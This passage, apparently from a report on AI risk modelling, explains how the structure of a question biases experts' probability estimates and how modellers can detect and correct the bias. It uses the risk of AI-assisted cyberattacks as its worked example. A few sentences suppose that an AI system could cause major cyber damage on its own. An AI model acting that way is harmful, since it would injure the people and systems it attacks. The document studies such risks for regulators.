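Neither direct estimates nor products are always closer to the truth, so a modeller needs to find out how much the structure has changed a particular panel's answers. If equivalent questions get different answers, the modeller can try to calculate what the experts really believe, redesign the questions, or report the difference.

### Showing experts more than one partition

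A modeller can use the linear formula for equal shares to work out an expert's belief from their answers on two forms. The expert judging a major cyberattack answered 22 percent on the form with two branches and 13 percent on the form with five. The equal shares on those forms are 50 and 20 percent, so w is the 9-point gap between the answers divided by the 30-point gap between the shares, or 0.3. The expert's belief is then (22 − 0.3 × 50) / 0.7 = 10 percent.

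A real expert's second answer may not be a fresh judgment. Someone who remembers saying 22 percent may say it again, and the modeller would wrongly conclude that the partition had no effect. A project report on the grants website Grantome describes two forms of this problem, which researchers call carryover. Some people give a number close to their last answer, while others use the laws of probability to calculate an answer from earlier ones. The researchers found carryover and partition dependence for most questions and most people. Changing the order or format of the questions reduced both biases but did not eliminate them.

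Random assignment to different trees avoids carryover because nobody sees more than one, but it requires many people. If experts' answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, a modeller needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9-point difference. With a panel of nine, split into groups of four and five, the modeller could reliably detect only differences of around 40 points or more. Small panels can do better if each expert judges some events on one version of the tree and the rest on the other, with the versions swapped for half the panel. Everyone then contributes to both sides of the comparison without judging the same event twice.

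For a quantity, such as the damage from an attack, the modeller can also move the boundaries between the ranges until the expert considers the ranges equally likely. The bias toward equal probabilities can't change answers that are already equal. The method fails if experts call the ranges equally likely only because they don't know which is more likely. In an experiment by Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 308 students at Berkeley judged how many heads would come up in ten tosses of a fair coin. Given the ranges 0 to 4, exactly 5, and 6 to 10, they gave each about a third on average, although the probability of exactly five heads is 24.6 percent.

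### Experts' own branches, and the whole before the parts

Experts can write their own branches before they see anyone else's. This removes the analyst's partition, but each expert's probabilities are then pulled toward equal shares across their own list. Suppose two experts both believe that 40 percent of major attacks would use ransomware, and each has a w of 0.3. One lists "ransomware" and "everything else", and gives ransomware 43 percent. The other lists "ransomware from criminal gangs", "ransomware from government-backed groups" and "everything else", and gives the two kinds of ransomware a combined 48 percent.

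If experts list the possible routes independently, the modeller must combine lists that don't match, which is the subject of *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently*. Independent lists are more clearly useful for finding omissions. If only one expert in nine thinks of a poisoned software update, the other eight have probably not given it enough probability under "any other route".

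*How Many Alternatives?* points out that there may be no single correct or complete partition, and considers how a decision-maker's preferences could determine which one to use. A regulator with a damage threshold, for example, mainly needs to know whether an attack will cross it. That is a good reason to use two branches, but doing so also pulls the probability people give a rare event toward one half.

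If the modeller asks experts for the overall probability before showing them the model's stages or pathways, that list cannot influence their estimate. Most of Good Judgment's superforecasters gave an overall figure that matched the product of their premise probabilities, so it could not serve as a separate check. A direct estimate recorded before they read the premises might have done so. But an expert who has just said 2 percent may choose stage probabilities that multiply to 2 percent. To avoid this carryover, the modeller can have half the panel estimate the whole first and the other half estimate the parts first, then compare the first half's direct estimates with the second half's products.

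### Interior additivity

In *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008), Clemen and Ulu developed a correction based on a regularity they call interior additivity. Suppose an expert judges the probability of one branch, and then the probability of that branch or another one. The increase should depend only on the branch added, whatever the expert started with. The rule doesn't apply when the expert starts from nothing or ends with every possibility.

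This follows from the linear formula for equal shares. In a yes-or-no question the equal share is one half, however many branches the event covers, so subtracting one answer from another cancels it and leaves (1 − w) times the belief in the added branch. The table shows this for an expert with a w of 0.3 who answers five separate questions about the worst AI-assisted cyberattack of the year.

| Event in the question | Expert's belief | Expert's answer |
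|---|---|---|
| Major damage | 10% | 22% |
| Lesser damage | 30% | 36% |
| No damage | 60% | 57% |
| Major or lesser damage | 40% | 43% |
| Major damage or none | 70% | 64% |

Adding major damage to lesser damage raises the expert's answer from 36 to 43 percent, and adding it to no damage raises the answer from 57 to 64 percent. Both increases are 7 points, much less than the 22 percent the expert gives to major damage alone. Adding lesser damage to major damage raises the answer by 21 points, and adding no damage to major damage raises it by 42. The increases of 7, 21 and 42 points total 70, and dividing each by that total gives the expert's beliefs: 10 percent for major damage, 30 percent for lesser damage and 60 percent for no damage.

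The correction requires each expert to answer several overlapping questions, but it doesn't require records of past attacks. Clemen and Ulu found that it left little or no partition dependence in their experiment, though they call their evidence preliminary. The correction suits continuous quantities best, because ranges such as "less than $10 million" and "less than $1 billion" overlap naturally, while few experts would expect to be asked about a combination of categories such as "major damage or none".

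Carryover can make this method fail too. An expert who remembers the first three answers may add them, giving 58 percent for major or lesser damage and 79 percent for major damage or none. The increases are then 22, 36 and 57 points, and the correction gives major damage 19 percent instead of 10.

Rare events are even harder. If the expert believes that major damage has a probability of 0.1 percent, adding it to another branch should raise that branch's answer by only 0.07 percentage points, which rounding would hide. Correcting a single answer with a known w doesn't solve the problem, because with w at 0.3, the linear formula turns an answer of 1 percent on a two-branch form into an impossible belief of −20 percent.

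### Corrections for rare events and earlier answers

The log-odds formula always gives a possible probability. For yes-or-no questions, the correction is:

Corrected odds = (judged odds)^(1/(1 − w))

With w at 0.3, the correction changes an answer of 1 percent to 0.14 percent. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* shows how to find w without knowing the true probabilities. The analyst asks a separate yes-or-no question about every branch of a partition, then chooses the w that makes the corrected answers add up to 100 percent. The method assumes that w is the same for every question.

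The paper applies this to the coin experiment, where the students also judged each of the eleven possible numbers of heads separately. Their average answers totalled 165 percent. The method gives a w of about 0.30 and corrected probabilities close to the true ones, although the students still seem to have overestimated the chances of exactly five heads and of very lopsided results.

That value of w does not apply to other partitions. In the paper's fits to the students' other answers, which use the true probabilities, the best w is 0.18 for all eleven results shown together, 0.95 for the three ranges and −1.17 for a version with five ranges. The negative value means the students' answers were further from equal shares than the true probabilities were. Using 0.30 to correct the three nearly equal answers would hardly change them, leaving exactly five heads at about 33 percent. A modeller should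 therefore measure w on the same kind of form that needs correcting.

Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, extended the linear approach to continuous quantities in questionnaires where earlier answers also act as anchors. Their model can be written out as:

Judged P = a × belief + b × equal share + c × previous answer + d × answer calculated from earlier ones

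The four weights add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.6 on the expert's belief of 10 percent, 0.2 on the equal share of 50 percent, 0.1 on the previous answer of 40 percent, and 0.1 on the 20 percent implied by the earlier answers. The expert then says 22 percent, the same answer as before, but equal shares are now only part of the reason for it.

To separate the influences, the researchers ask redundant questions and use weighted least squares, which finds the beliefs and weights that best fit all the answers. Even a quantity with three ranges has five unknowns: two probabilities and three weights. The third probability and the fourth weight follow from the others. The analyst therefore needs more than five answers per expert to allow for random error. Prava and colleagues found that the amount of bias depended on the order of the questions and on whether they appeared on the same page. Because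 some bias remained even with careful design, they recommend using the fitted model to suggest corrections. Running the risk model with both the stated and the corrected probabilities would show whether the correction changes the decision.

### Repairing chains and lists

None of these corrections finds a missing pathway or a stage probability that ignores the earlier stages. For a chain, the modeller can name a cause that several stages share and ask about each stage with and without it. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that criminals get an AI system able to run attacks with little human help. If they do, the three stages of the cyberattack have probabilities of 80, 50 and 40 percent. If they don't, the figures are 30, 15 and 10 percent. The total is:

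0.25 × (0.80 × 0.50 × 0.40) + 0.75 × (0.30 × 0.15 × 0.10) = 0.043

An expert who averaged the two cases separately at each stage would give 42.5, 23.75 and 17.5 percent, which multiply to only 1.8 percent. Naming the cause more than doubles the estimate, but it also requires seven judgments instead of three. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling such connections can add parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. With five yes-or-no causes, an expert might have to judge a single stage under 32 different combinations.

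The modeller can also add routes that bypass a stage. In the original chain, there was a 60 percent chance that no group would launch an attack and a 30 percent chance that defences would stop every attempt. An AI system might cause the damage on its own in 0.5 percent of the cases where no group attacks, and shutting computers down to stop an attack might cause it in 1 percent of the cases where defences succeed. Each route adds 0.3 percentage points, which raises the total from 2.0 to 2.6 percent. But small probabilities are easy to exaggerate. If the expert halves the log-odds of both, the two routes together add 6.7 points instead of 0.6.

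Another check is to write safety as a conjunction, as Soares proposed for AI catastrophe. A year is safe only if ransomware, sabotage and every other route all stay below the threshold. An expert might give these three conditions probabilities of 98, 98.5 and 97 percent, each assuming the ones before it hold. They multiply to 93.6 percent. Adding the chain's 2 percent estimate of the risk leaves 4.4 percent unaccounted for, which is more than twice that estimate.

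If the product is 2 percent and the same expert's direct estimate is 5 percent, the modeller can ask which stages should change. To reach 5 percent by changing only the chance of getting past the defences, the expert would have to raise it from 25 to 62.5 percent. Raising all three stages by the same factor would take them from 40, 25 and 20 percent to about 54, 34 and 27. An expert who finds neither change believable should consider whether the direct estimate is too high or includes routes that the chain leaves out.

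### Why averaging may not help

When two structures give different results, it is better to investigate the difference than to average them. The average is closer to the truth than both estimates only if they lie on opposite sides of it and the larger error is less than three times the smaller one. If both estimates are too high or both are too low, the average is always worse than the better of the two. For example, the expert who believed 10 percent answered 22 and 13 percent on two forms. The average, 17.5 percent, is further from 10 percent than 13 percent is.

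Averaging the estimates from two structures guarantees an error no larger than the average of their errors, so it is a reasonable choice for a modeller who doesn't know which structure is better. Weather forecasters can improve on this by weighting each model according to how well it has predicted past weather. Jackson and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI risk, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to set the weights.

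They also argue that agreement between models with different assumptions should increase confidence, but this is sound only if the models don't share a distortion. If two forms offer no option between 0 and 1 percent, their estimates could agree closely and both be far too high. Jackson and colleagues make a more modest case for comparing rankings. If two models give different estimates of the total damage but rank the same defence first, the difference may not affect the choice of defence.

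### What AI risk modellers check

Murray and colleagues base their method on the IDEA protocol ("investigate", "discuss", "estimate" and "aggregate"). As in the 2025 malware workshop, experts answer alone, discuss their reasons and revise their answers, and the modeller then combines the revised answers mathematically. For the nine cyber models, the modellers calculated the distribution of total harm using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges.

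Discussion can correct misunderstandings and raise missed considerations. But if everyone discusses the same tree and the same baseline, the panel can agree on an answer it would not have reached with a different tree. Murray and colleagues' six-step method does not include a second tree, a direct estimate of the total before the parts are estimated, or different baselines for different groups.

Murray and colleagues had experts review the baselines, compared human estimates with those of language models for one scenario, and calculated how much each factor contributed to the uncertainty in the total. These checks can reveal an implausible input or show which input matters most, but they don't measure the effect of structure.

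The experts at Jackson and colleagues' 2026 workshop proposed more checks. A sensitivity analysis varies one input at a time to see how much the result changes. Shapley values divide a result among the inputs by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the modeller could add them. If the ranking of the inputs stays the same when different people supply the estimates, the model is at least stable. Controlled trials of how much AI helps novice hackers could test individual parts of a model.

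The sensitivity and Shapley checks could fail to detect a missing branch, because both use only the inputs already in the tree. Comparing several models, which the workshop also favoured, comes closer to testing the structure. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that expert judgment is open to mental biases and needs an experienced facilitator, but their list of open problems does not include a test for partition dependence, unpacking or anchoring.

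Language models used as estimators show some of these effects, but not always the ones people show. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, an AI system built to answer questions with probabilities, and the language model Qwen3.8-27B on 160 items with three possible labels each. Jev's separate probabilities for the three labels totalled 114 percent on average, while Qwen3.8-27B showed no such excess, and neither system showed the unpacking effect. Findings on anchoring conflict. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites Huang and colleagues (2025), who found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models, and Lou and Sun (2026), who found that stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when told to ignore the anchor. Jhang also cites a comparison in which GPT-5 made conjunction errors in 18.8 percent of judgments,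 compared with 58.5 percent for people. In Jhang's own experiments, asking for weights along with several estimates raised the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points. Language models are still convenient for testing forms, because a modeller can ask about the same event under many trees in separate sessions, so that earlier answers don't affect later ones, but the results may not apply to human experts.

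### A protocol for the cyberattack estimate

A modeller could combine several of these methods to estimate the probability that an AI-assisted cyberattack does major damage within twelve months:

1. Define the event, and check that every expert understands it in the same way, including whether an AI system acting alone counts.
2. Ask each expert for a direct estimate, in private, before showing any baseline, stage or pathway. Allow answers below 1 percent, and record the estimate.
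3. Randomly give half the experts the three-stage chain and the other half the list of pathways. Include routes around the stages in the chain and a residual branch in the list. Ask which pathway will cross the threshold first.
4. After a break, have each half complete the other structure. Use the answers from before the break to compare the structures, since carryover may affect the later ones.
5. Calculate each expert's own product and sum before taking any medians. Then show the experts their three results and ask which inputs they would change, and why.

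The table gives invented answers for one expert. The last term in each chain calculation covers routes that bypass the stages. The terms in the list cover ransomware, sabotage and any other route.

| Method | First result | Result after review |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Chain | 0.40 × 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.003 = 1.5% | 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.003 = 2.1% |
| List | 1.5% + 1.0% + 2.0% = 4.5% | 1.5% + 1.0% + 0.8% = 3.3% |

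The expert raised the probability of the second stage after realising that they had originally pictured ordinary criminals, not a group already capable of launching such an attack. They also lowered the probability of "any other route" because it made little sense to rate unknown methods twice as likely as sabotage. Both changes have a reason, but the wish to appear consistent could also have influenced them, so the modeller should publish the first results as well.

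For the whole panel, the modeller should report the median and spread of each method's results, before and after review, and keep disagreement between experts separate from disagreement between methods. This expert's three final results range from 2.0 to 3.3 percent, but this range is not a confidence interval, because all three could be too high or too low.

If the regulator's limit is 3 percent, the direct estimate and the chain are below it and the list is above it. The analyst should report that the decision depends on the method, and that the list's total would meet the limit only if "any other route" were 0.5 percent or less. Evidence about what belongs in that branch would help the regulator more than an average of the three results.
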